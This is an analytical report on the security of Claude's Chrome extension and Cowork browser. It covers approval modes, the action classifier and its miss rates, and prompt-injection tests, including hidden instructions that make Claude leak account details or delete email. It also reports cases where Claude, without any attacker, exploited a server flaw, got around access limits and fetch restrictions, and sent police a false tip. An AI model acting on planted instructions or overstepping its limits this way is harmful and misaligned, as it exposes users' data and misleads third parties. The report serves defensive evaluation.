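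There is also little evidence of adoption. *How to Use Claude's Chrome Extension and Browser Agent*, a guide on the website of the software vendor Fast.io, reports that nine million users had installed the extension by June 2026, citing Chrome Web Store data. If the figure is right, the extension was already popular before it became a Cowork session. But people who install the extension may not use it regularly, and the count predates the new panel by two months. Anthropic's study of 1.2 million Cowork sessions uses even older data, from May. Neither source can show how many people use the Cowork panel or how many have switched back to the classic one.

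## How Claude's browser actions are approved or blocked

Users of the side panel can choose one of three permission modes in the message box. The mode determines who or what reviews an action before Claude takes it.

| Mode | Who or what reviews an action | When Claude asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user | Before each action, unless the user has allowed everything on that website |
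| Automatically approve | The action classifier, an automatic check | Before a few sensitive actions, and sometimes after a block |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody | Before a few sensitive actions |

The extension already offered all three modes on 2 August 2026, ten days before Anthropic released the Cowork panel, but Anthropic's guide did not specify a default. The Cowork panel starts in "Automatically approve". An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and the rollout was still under way in late November.

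Anthropic says that on Enterprise plans, new Cowork tasks start in "Manually approve" everywhere except the Chrome side panel. An employee used to approving each step in the desktop app may therefore find that Claude doesn't ask for approval in the side panel, where it can use all their logins.

Anthropic recommends "Skip all approvals" only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. Few web pages meet that standard, since the user can't see text that an attacker has hidden.

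### One form, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude to collect invoices from several suppliers' portals, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one of them for Claude to copy the page's account details into a form on another website and submit it. Anthropic has three defences against this in the default mode.

Claude may recognise the message as an attack and ignore it. Anthropic trains its models on a library of prompt injections gathered from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, and it adds any new attack that works against a current model. The training teaches Claude to refuse planted instructions even when they sound urgent or official, but a new attack may not resemble anything in the library.

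A probe also scans the page before Claude reads it. If the probe detects a likely injection, it adds a warning that Claude should treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting. The probe doesn't remove the suspicious text, so Claude still has to follow the warning.

If Claude tries to submit the form anyway, the action classifier compares the submission with the user's request. The user asked for invoices and said nothing about sending account details to another website, so the classifier should block the form. If the user had asked Claude to request a missing invoice through the supplier's own form, the classifier should allow the submission without a prompt.

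After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. Here it could skip the form and move on to the next invoice. If the blocks continue, the panel goes back to asking the user about each step. In Claude Code, the limit is three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once the user approves the next action, automatic approval resumes. The panel may use the same limits, but Anthropic has given no numbers for it.

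Anthropic has described what the classifier checks in different ways. On 12 August, Anthropic wrote that the classifier checks "anything consequential", such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. Two weeks later, Anthropic's examples included opening a new website and typing text into a page. According to the permissions guide, every action is reviewed. In Claude Code, read-only actions don't go through the classifier, and the same may be true of reading a web page.

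### How the action classifier works

The browser uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic has written much more about. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a separate language model that checks actions in two stages. In the first, it outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If it flags one, it reviews the same material again and reasons through it before making a final decision.

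In Claude Code, the classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain planted instructions.

According to Anthropic, the classifier can see the latest screenshot when Claude uses a browser, which makes it less isolated there. It probably needs the image to identify which button a click would hit. The screenshot wouldn't show invisible text, but it could include an attacker's visible message in an email or customer review. Anthropic hasn't explained how the classifier deals with such messages.

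Because the classifier doesn't see what Claude has read, it can't always tell where a detail came from. Anthropic's example is a job number that the user never mentioned, which Claude might have looked up or made up. A similar problem could arise in the browser if a user asks Claude to email a supplier's accounts department and a planted line on the website gives a false address. The email would still look like what the user requested. If the user includes the correct address in the request, the classifier can compare it with the one Claude uses.

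Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, as of 24 November, also describes rules for Claude in Chrome. By default, the classifier blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to a different site. It allows Claude to open a web address that the user named. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to submit anything until they have checked it. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit until the user lifts it. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the limit may be lost if the message that set it is removed. Anthropic doesn't say whether all of this also applies to the side panel.

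Connectors, which Claude can also use from the Cowork panel, are an exception to the promise that the classifier reviews every action. In the automatic mode, a connector tool that the user has set to "Always allow" runs without this review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. In late November, Anthropic was gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting that lets users require approval every time Claude uses a particular tool, such as one that sends email. This setting applies even in "Skip all approvals".

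### How often the classifier is wrong

The published rates of missed and wrongly blocked actions come from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in March that, in testing, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of a set of only 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

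In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately ambiguous tasks and got much worse results than Anthropic. Their 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but not how far Claude could go, and 81% of the dangerous actions went through. One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because Claude Code doesn't check edits to files within a project. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different tasks, and they don't claim that Anthropic's figures are wrong.

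Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included a set Anthropic could not study beforehand, which is some evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks.

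| Test in Claude Code | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | Not reported |

These percentages can't be applied to the browser classifier, because the tests involved programming and it works from different information. But office requests can be just as ambiguous as the prompts Ji and colleagues wrote. "Tidy up the supplier list" might mean correcting the spelling or deleting old suppliers. Ji and colleagues' result is a good reason to say exactly what Claude may change, even though nobody knows how often the browser classifier would get such a case wrong.

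### Should a person approve each action?

Anthropic argues for automatic approval on the grounds that people stop reading permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence, and the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

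The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Someone using their own supplier accounts may be more careful, and a request to submit a form may be easier to judge than a line of code. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to the browser, because a task across forty portals could produce hundreds of prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. This comparison is weaker because Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, and people may choose manual approval when the work is risky.

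Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic approval is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent tests. He describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions for Claude to download some files before testing the code. The step looks routine, but the download tool steals data. He doesn't see how any automatic check could stop this, and a person who trusted the instructions would probably miss it too, so he prefers to limit what an agent can reach.

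According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of the plan rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but people evidently read plans more closely. The Cowork panel no longer offers a plan, so its manual mode relies on users approving individual actions, which is the weaker form of review.

Still, Anthropic doesn't recommend automatic approval for everything. It acknowledged in March that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar websites and actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message. Users can change modes during a task, so someone could let Claude collect the invoices automatically and switch to manual approval before it emails anyone. They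 would then see few enough prompts to read them.

### What needs consent and what Claude may not do

Some rules apply in every mode. As of 12 November, Anthropic requires the user's explicit consent before Claude does any of the following:

- changes permission settings
- grants an authorisation, such as letting another app use an account
- enters potentially sensitive information into a website
- permanently deletes files, emails or messages

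Anthropic prohibits these actions even if the user agrees:

- making purchases or other financial transactions, including trades
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- giving investment or financial advice
- modifying system files
- carrying out instructions found in emails or web content

On 30 August, Anthropic still prohibited Claude from permanent deletion, but by 12 November Claude could do it with the user's consent. The new rule is more useful for someone clearing out old emails, but a careless click can now permanently delete messages they wanted to keep.

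The rules are also inconsistent about sensitive data. The safety page, which Anthropic had updated by 29 November, prohibits Claude from entering it, but the permissions guide allows Claude to do so with consent. The safety page also bans collecting images of faces and bypassing captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

Anthropic doesn't say which prohibitions it enforces with a separate technical barrier, so a prohibition may be only as reliable as Claude's training. Prompt injection is still a problem because Anthropic can't always prevent Claude from following instructions in web content.

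Claude cannot open adult sites or sites known for pirated content. Anthropic says its list of blocked sites probably has gaps and asks users to report them. It blocked financial sites during the pilot, but by late November 2026 Claude could access them with the user's permission. Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts.

On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action. The user can allow one action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. Even on a site with permanent approval, Claude should ask before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorisation. Users can review and withdraw these approvals in the extension's settings, which also show a history of permissions. Companies can also set their own site lists.

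### Can Claude buy things?

Anthropic's documents conflict on whether Claude may make purchases. The 12 August announcement says that Claude asks before making a purchase, as it did in the pilot. But on 2 August the permissions guide prohibited purchases, and it still did on 12 November, so a policy change between August and November doesn't explain the conflict.

Anthropic wrote on its product page in late November that purchases "wait for you". This could mean that Claude asks for approval, or that the user has to complete the purchase. 1Password was clearer when it launched its Claude integration in July, and included completing a purchase in its list of things Claude can do.

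The prohibition on handling card data doesn't rule out purchases, because many shops store the customer's card and need only a click to place an order. Claude may not refuse to make that click. Users can ask it to fill the basket and stop, then check the order and pay themselves.

### Signing in with 1Password

Users who are not signed in to a website can let 1Password fill in the login for Claude. The feature was in beta on Macs when Anthropic wrote *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, and it requires both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions.

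When Claude reaches a login page, it sends a request to 1Password. The 1Password app shows the user which login Claude requested, and the user can approve it, choose another or refuse. They confirm the decision, for example with a fingerprint. The app then sends the encrypted login to 1Password's browser extension, which fills in the page.

The password has to appear in the page briefly, so Claude stops reading the page during that time. The extension enters the password and any one-time code, submits the form and checks that the submission worked. If it didn't, the extension clears the fields before Claude reads the page again. According to 1Password, Claude learns the name of the saved login, the username and the associated websites, but not the password. The approval expires when the session ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

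1Password fills in a login only on a website that matches the address saved with it, so a phishing site that imitates a supplier's portal won't get the password from Claude. While Claude controls a tab, 1Password hides its buttons and suggestions there so that Claude can't use them to reach other logins. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that users can turn this protection off.

According to 1Password, the feature doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device, and signing in through another account, such as a Google account, may not work. The feature also can't fill in credit card details.

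1Password doesn't control what Claude does after signing in. If a planted instruction then leads Claude to change a delivery address or forward an invoice, hiding the password from Claude doesn't prevent it. Hiding the password also doesn't help on websites where the user is already signed in. The website still receives the password, and an attacker who has taken over the Mac may be able to get around the protections. The main benefit is that a successful attack on Claude won't reveal a password the attacker could reuse.

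### Which work to avoid, and who is responsible

Anthropic also strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for legal documents, medical information, or websites that contain other people's personal data. This advice applies in every permission mode and covers a good deal of ordinary office work, since customer databases and staff directories contain personal data.

If Claude suddenly changes the subject, opens an unexpected website or asks for sensitive information, the user should stop the task and report it. A scheduled task may run when nobody is watching, so Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to reverse. It also recommends checking the results after each run.

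Users are responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including the messages it sends and the data it changes, even when Anthropic's own classifier approved the action. They also have to follow each website's terms of service, including any limits on automated access. For example, someone who wants Claude to collect invoices from forty suppliers would need to check whether each supplier's portal allows it.

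## What the prompt-injection tests found, August 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic measures Claude's resistance to prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants. In the first browser tests, in August 2025, nearly a quarter of the attacks succeeded. A year later, Anthropic reported rates of 0% for three of its newest models and 0.3% for a fourth, with all safeguards on. Anthropic ran almost all of these tests itself and changed the attacks during that year.

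### The pilot tests

For the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude on 123 cases that represented 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up and said no further confirmation was needed. While going through the inbox, Claude read the email and deleted the user's messages without asking.

Across all cases, 23.6% of attacks succeeded before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. The safeguards included clearer standing instructions on sensitive data and a block on some categories of website. With these safeguards, Claude identified the clean-up email as probable phishing and did not act on it.

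The first figure is 29 of the 123 cases. The second doesn't match any whole number of cases, so Anthropic probably ran some of them more than once. The starting point is also slightly unclear, because Anthropic describes the 23.6% as the rate without safeguards in its text but refers to a version with "only previous safety mitigations" in its chart caption.

Anthropic separately tested four types of attack specific to browsers. Some hid instructions in form fields that a person can't see, and others put them in a web address or the title of a tab. The new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. But Anthropic had worked on defences against these attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well the safeguards stop attacks Anthropic hadn't thought of. Anthropic also didn't publish how many attacks the set contained.

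All the pilot tests used an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asked for consent only before highly sensitive actions. Most pilot users had more protection because they kept the default setting, in which Claude asked more often. The test results are more relevant to the Cowork panel, which approves most actions automatically.

### Willison's objection

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" (Willison, 2025). Two days earlier, he had written that he expected it to be impossible to build a safe AI agent in a browser extension.

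Beyond the size of the number, he had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such a tool without completely reliable protection. A spam filter that misses one message in nine is still useful, but an attacker may need to get into a mailbox only once. Attackers can also learn which attacks work and send more of them.

Willison noted that the figure came from the autonomous mode and that Anthropic did not recommend using it. He called the company's approach the most clear-sighted he had seen, but he didn't think ordinary users could be expected to make good decisions about these risks. Anthropic's later experiment with Claude Code, in which most testers let a dangerous command through, supports this view. The company took the result as a reason to automate approval, whereas Willison doubted that anyone should release the product.

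Anthropic wanted to study more kinds of attack and get the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It published new results in November 2025, when it opened the beta to all Max subscribers.

### The adaptive attacker of November 2025

For the November test, Anthropic replaced the fixed list of cases with an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic counted only the attacks the model encountered. The company tested four models with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the start of the pilot, and with the improved safeguards it was releasing that day.

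| Model | No safeguards | Pilot safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards lowered the attack success rate more than the choice of model did. They reduced every model's rate by at least 80%, while switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, the newest and most resistant of the four, reduced it by about 40%. The pilot safeguards had halved the success rate in August, but against this attacker they stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and only one in twenty of those aimed at Opus 4.5.

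Each percentage comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Many of these were repeated attacks on the same environment, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated attacks would. If the attacker used all its allowed attempts on every environment, there were only a few dozen environments.

The rate is also a share of attempts, and an attacker with 100 attempts needs only one success. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded must have been at least as high, and was probably much higher. Anthropic used that measure in a later browser test with 148 environments. Without added safeguards, the attacker succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 in about 80% of the environments, but against Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model with restricted access, in only one environment.

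Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

### The tests behind the general release

By August 2026, Anthropic had retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and the action classifier. Anthropic dates this test to the pilot but discusses it alongside the November results, so it was probably the adaptive attacker or an early version of it, rather than the 123 fixed cases.

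The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without added safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the probes and the classifier, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, found that all involved low-severity scenarios and said it was working on them.

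The most worrying result is that the new attacks still succeeded against the older Opus 4.5 16.7% of the time, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Much the same safeguards had cut the adaptive attacker's success rate against that model from 8.0% to 1.4%, but they did almost nothing against the new attacks. Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target, and the 0% success rates from August 2026 could also rise once someone finds attacks that the current probes and classifier don't recognise.

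The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is probably less important. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions in some areas, and Fable 5 passes some requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of answering them. These differences may explain the 0.3%, or it may be chance.

### Was the extension ready?

Anthropic said its defences gave it the confidence to make Claude in Chrome generally available on 26 August. The results support that decision better than the November results would have, because the attacks were stronger and their measured success rates were lower.

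The general release widened access less than its name suggests, because every paid plan had been able to use the extension since December 2025, when the best published rate was 1.4%. The August 2026 decision to approve actions automatically mattered more for security, because it removed most of the user's chances to stop an attack. Anthropic's best results do cover this arrangement, because they include the classifier that replaced the user's approval. But Anthropic did not publish results for the same attacks against users who approve each step, so the results can't show whether automatic or step-by-step approval is safer in the browser.

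On 29 November, Anthropic's safety page still gave an older attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the figure comes from an internal test that combines known attack techniques, which sounds like the adaptive attacker it retired in August. On the same page, Anthropic warns that new attacks may get past the defences and steal data.

### Results in the system cards

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The cards from the summer of 2026 generally report progress on prompt injection, though it was uneven. The Sonnet 5 card describes a particular improvement over Sonnet 4.6, measured partly on a new benchmark. Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, according to its card. The Opus 5 card reports larger gains. Of all Anthropic's tests of agent safety, Opus 5 improved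 most over Opus 4.8 in those on prompt injection, including in the browser.

The Decoder reported from the Opus 5 card that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. It also reported the card's results from a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Gray Swan test isn't specific to Chrome, but it is a useful check on Anthropic's own tests because an outside company designed it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, had similar rates on the same test, at 2.6% and 2.8%.

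Anthropic has released newer models since the August announcement, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The August rates apply to that summer's models and may not carry over to newer ones used in the side panel.

### Why the results are not one trend

The same model can get very different results depending on the test, so the fall in the results with safeguards from 11.2% to 1.4% to 0% is not necessarily evidence of a year of steady progress.

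| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Adaptive attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Original test, repeated by August 2026 | Opus 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The attacks and several other parts of the test changed between November and August, so the twelvefold difference in Opus 4.5's results doesn't mean the model became that much easier to attack.

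One change was to the grader, the AI model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. The grader Anthropic used in November was no longer available, so the company switched to a more capable grading system and reviewed the successful attacks by hand. The new method produces fewer false positives, or failed attacks counted as successes. This alone could lower the measured rate of successful attacks without making Claude any safer.

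The tests also differed in how much Claude reasoned before acting. In November, Anthropic tested models with extended thinking, a setting for longer reasoning, switched off. Fable 5 can't run without thinking, so Anthropic left thinking on for the later comparison. Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, while the newer models used adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons. Anthropic also ran the later models in Cowork, whereas the November test used the extension as it was then.

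Anthropic calculates success rates using only the attacks that reach the model, because Claude sometimes completes a task without opening the page that contains the planted instruction. If a tester plants 1,000 attacks, Claude encounters 500 and 10 succeed, the success rate is 2% by this method but would be 1% if all planted attacks counted. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models in the August test, so a rate based on all planted attacks would make it look somewhat better. Anthropic didn't specify which denominator it used for the pilot.

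Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 resisted the red-teamers' attacks much better than Opus 4.5, and differences in thinking settings are unlikely to explain a fall from 17.6% to 3.8%. The models have improved, but these tests can't show how much the risk to users fell over the year. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

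### What rates of 0.3% and 0% mean

If 100 attacks reach the model and each independently has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26% (1 − 0.997^100). With 1,000 attacks, it rises to 95%. At November's rate of 1.4%, the chance with 100 attacks would be 76%.

The 26% figure overstates the risk to a person who visits 100 web pages, because most pages contain no attack and few of the attacks that do exist are likely to be as good as those of professional red-teamers. The calculation is more relevant to an attacker who can reach many users, for example by placing the same text in thousands of emails, and who doesn't mind which user's Claude obeys.

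Real attacks aren't independent either. VentureBeat reported results from a test in which Opus 4.6 controlled a computer's screen, with extended thinking and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts had been independent, ten would have been enough to exceed 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Repeating a failed attack may therefore achieve little, but an attack that has worked once could well work again on another user's computer.

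Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. A good result in one kind of work is poor evidence about another, so the newer models' browser results shouldn't be applied to the rest of Cowork.

A result of 0% is harder to interpret than one of 0.3%, because it depends entirely on how many attacks the testers tried. If the true success rate were 10%, a test with only five attacks would still find no successes 59% of the time. Statisticians often use a rule of thumb for such cases: after a run of failures with no success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of attempts. The exact limits, at the usual 95% confidence level, are as follows:

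| Attacks tried, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 129 scenarios in the Opus 5 system card are thus consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one independent attack. Anthropic's August announcement gives no sample size for its zeros, so they set no upper limit. Fable 5's rate, which rounds to 0.3%, implies at least 286 attacks, since one success in any smaller number would round to a higher rate. If the other models faced about as many, one success against Fable 5 and none against Opus 5 would be no evidence that Opus 5 is safer.

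Even a very large sample covers only the kinds of attack the testers included. The pilot safeguards stopped every attack in the browser-specific set in August 2025, but three months later the adaptive attacker got past most of them.

### What a successful attack could reach

The success rate also doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do with the user's logins. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026), a warning based on research by the security company Zenity Labs, mentions Google Drive, Slack and companies' internal tools. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes a hijacked Claude taking data from Gmail, GitHub or Google Drive, and sending emails, deleting data or sharing documents in the user's name.

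The Cowork panel also has connectors and saved context. In the supplier invoice example, an attacker who plants text in one portal might want the other suppliers' prices, which Claude has already read and still has in the session. If the user has connected a mailbox, the attacker may not need a suitable website to send the prices out. The session also continues after Claude leaves the page. If Claude reads a planted instruction in the morning and the user continues the conversation in the desktop app that afternoon, the text may still be in the context when Claude has access to local files.

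Anthropic's August announcement does not give a separate attack success rate for sessions that combine the browser with connectors and files. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the combination makes attacks more likely to succeed or only makes successful attacks more damaging.

Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails, however persuasive the instruction is. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the attack success rate, which is why a lower rate didn't satisfy him.

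Someone who uses the side panel while logged in to a mailbox has all three. The mailbox holds private data, anyone can send an email to it, and Claude can reply. The invoice task is similar, because Claude has to read the suppliers' pages and the user's account data. Claude doesn't need to email anyone for this task, so the user could switch off the email connector for that session. That removes one way for data to leave, but the browser can still submit forms on other websites.

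IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) gives companies much the same advice. The security research firm recommends removing capabilities an agent doesn't need, such as sending email or uploading files, so that it can never access sensitive information, communicate externally and read untrusted web content at the same time. One of its advisers, Adrian Sanabria, argues that no patch will fully solve the problem until models can distinguish trusted instructions from other text they read. He considers it a very bad idea to connect an agent to a browser without separating the part that reads content from the part that can access personal data.

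Anthropic's approach keeps all three capabilities and puts checks such as the action classifier between them. This lets Claude do more work, including most of the tasks Anthropic advertises. However, the checks only reduce the chance of a leak, whereas an agent with no access to a mailbox can't leak its contents. The difference hardly matters for public research, but a user with a mailbox full of contracts has good reason to prefer the stricter approach.

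### Flaws in the extension itself

The injection tests measure whether Claude obeys planted text. They don't measure ordinary security flaws in the extension's software, and researchers reported several:

- Koi reported a flaw on 26 December 2025, which Anthropic fixed in the extension on 15 January 2026, and the company Arkose Labs fixed a related flaw in its own software on 19 February.
- LayerX found a flaw that, according to CyberInsider, it reported on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it only partially in version 1.0.70.
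- Manifold Security reported two flaws on 21 May 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) found that Anthropic had not patched either by 14 July.
- Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, described further research in September that covered Claude in Chrome and several competing products.
- Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, reported a related flaw in Dispatch on 4 November 2026 and argued that the underlying design remains in Cowork sessions, although Anthropic is retiring Dispatch.

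Anthropic had closed both of Manifold's reports. It told Manifold that it was already tracking the cause of the first under LayerX's earlier report, and it did not consider the second a flaw that needed fixing. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and confirmed that both problems remained. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) also covered the dispute. IANS still described the flaws as unpatched on 20 July.

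Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed a fix since then. It may have fixed the flaws without announcing it, perhaps when it rebuilt the side panel in August, but the closed reports are not evidence of that. The general release announcement, six weeks after The Hacker News article, covers prompt injection at length but doesn't mention the extension flaws. That omission is significant for deciding whether the product was secure enough.

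The risk in Manifold's case comes from other extensions in the same browser. The Hacker News advised users to turn off the mode in which Claude acts without asking, and to review any extension with permission to read or change data on Claude's website. A separate browser profile with no other extensions would also help.

### When Claude errs without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a different kind of failure. It sorts cases from the company's tests and its staff's own use of Claude into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

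None of these categories depends on a planted instruction. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case close to what Claude does in Chrome. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was false because the model had seen nobody, and police might have spent time on it.

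A prompt-injection test can't detect this because it measures how many attacks succeed, and there was no attack here. A model could have a 0% attack success rate on every test Anthropic has published and still send a false statement to the police.

The October report doesn't give an error rate for the side panel either. It lists examples from Anthropic's tests and internal use, but not the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic responded to the problem by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Customers still use the extension on live websites.

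The action classifier should catch some of these mistakes, such as sending a tip to the police when the user only asked Claude to read about a case. It is more likely to miss a detail that Claude made up in a form the user asked it to submit. Someone who has Claude register their company on a supplier's portal, for example, should check that it hasn't guessed the number of employees or the expected order volume.

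## The browser built into Cowork and the alternatives to it

Two weeks after the side panel became a Cowork session, Anthropic gave Claude its own browser in the desktop app. Until then, Cowork could only use websites through the user's Chrome, with the extension installed. Many tasks, such as comparing ten suppliers' published prices, need a browser but not the user's own. Access to the user's mailbox doesn't help with such a task, and it makes a successful attack more harmful.

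Anthropic announced the built-in browser on 26 August 2026 and released it to Pro, Max and Team subscribers over the following week. Enterprise administrators could turn it on immediately. It needs no extension, so people who normally use Edge, Brave or Firefox don't have to install Chrome.

When a Cowork task involves a website, the browser opens in a panel beside the conversation. Claude can do the same things there as in Chrome, and the user can watch or get on with other work. The browser runs on the user's computer and the session that directs it runs on Anthropic's servers, so the desktop app has to stay open and online. The browser starts without the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords, which protects the user's other accounts, but whatever Claude reads in it still goes to Anthropic.

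### Importing logins

The first time the built-in browser opens, it offers to import the user's login cookies so that it can open pages that require a login, such as a supplier's invoices. The user chooses which browser to copy the cookies from and which sites to include. They can also sign in to a site by hand.

In August, users could import from Chrome, Edge and Firefox on a Mac, but only from Firefox on Windows and Linux. By 25 November, Anthropic had added Brave and Chromium and given Linux users the same choice as Mac users. Chrome users on Windows still had to sign in to each site by hand, and Safari users could not import at all.

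Anthropic also reversed the default for banking, email and single sign-on sites. On 26 August, Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* stated that these sites stayed unchecked unless the user selected them. In the 25 November version of the page, every site starts selected and the user has to clear the unwanted ones. Banking, email and sign-in sites are labelled and listed first so they are easier to spot, but a user who continues without changing the selection gives Claude all of them. News coverage from August, such as eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026), describes the old default.

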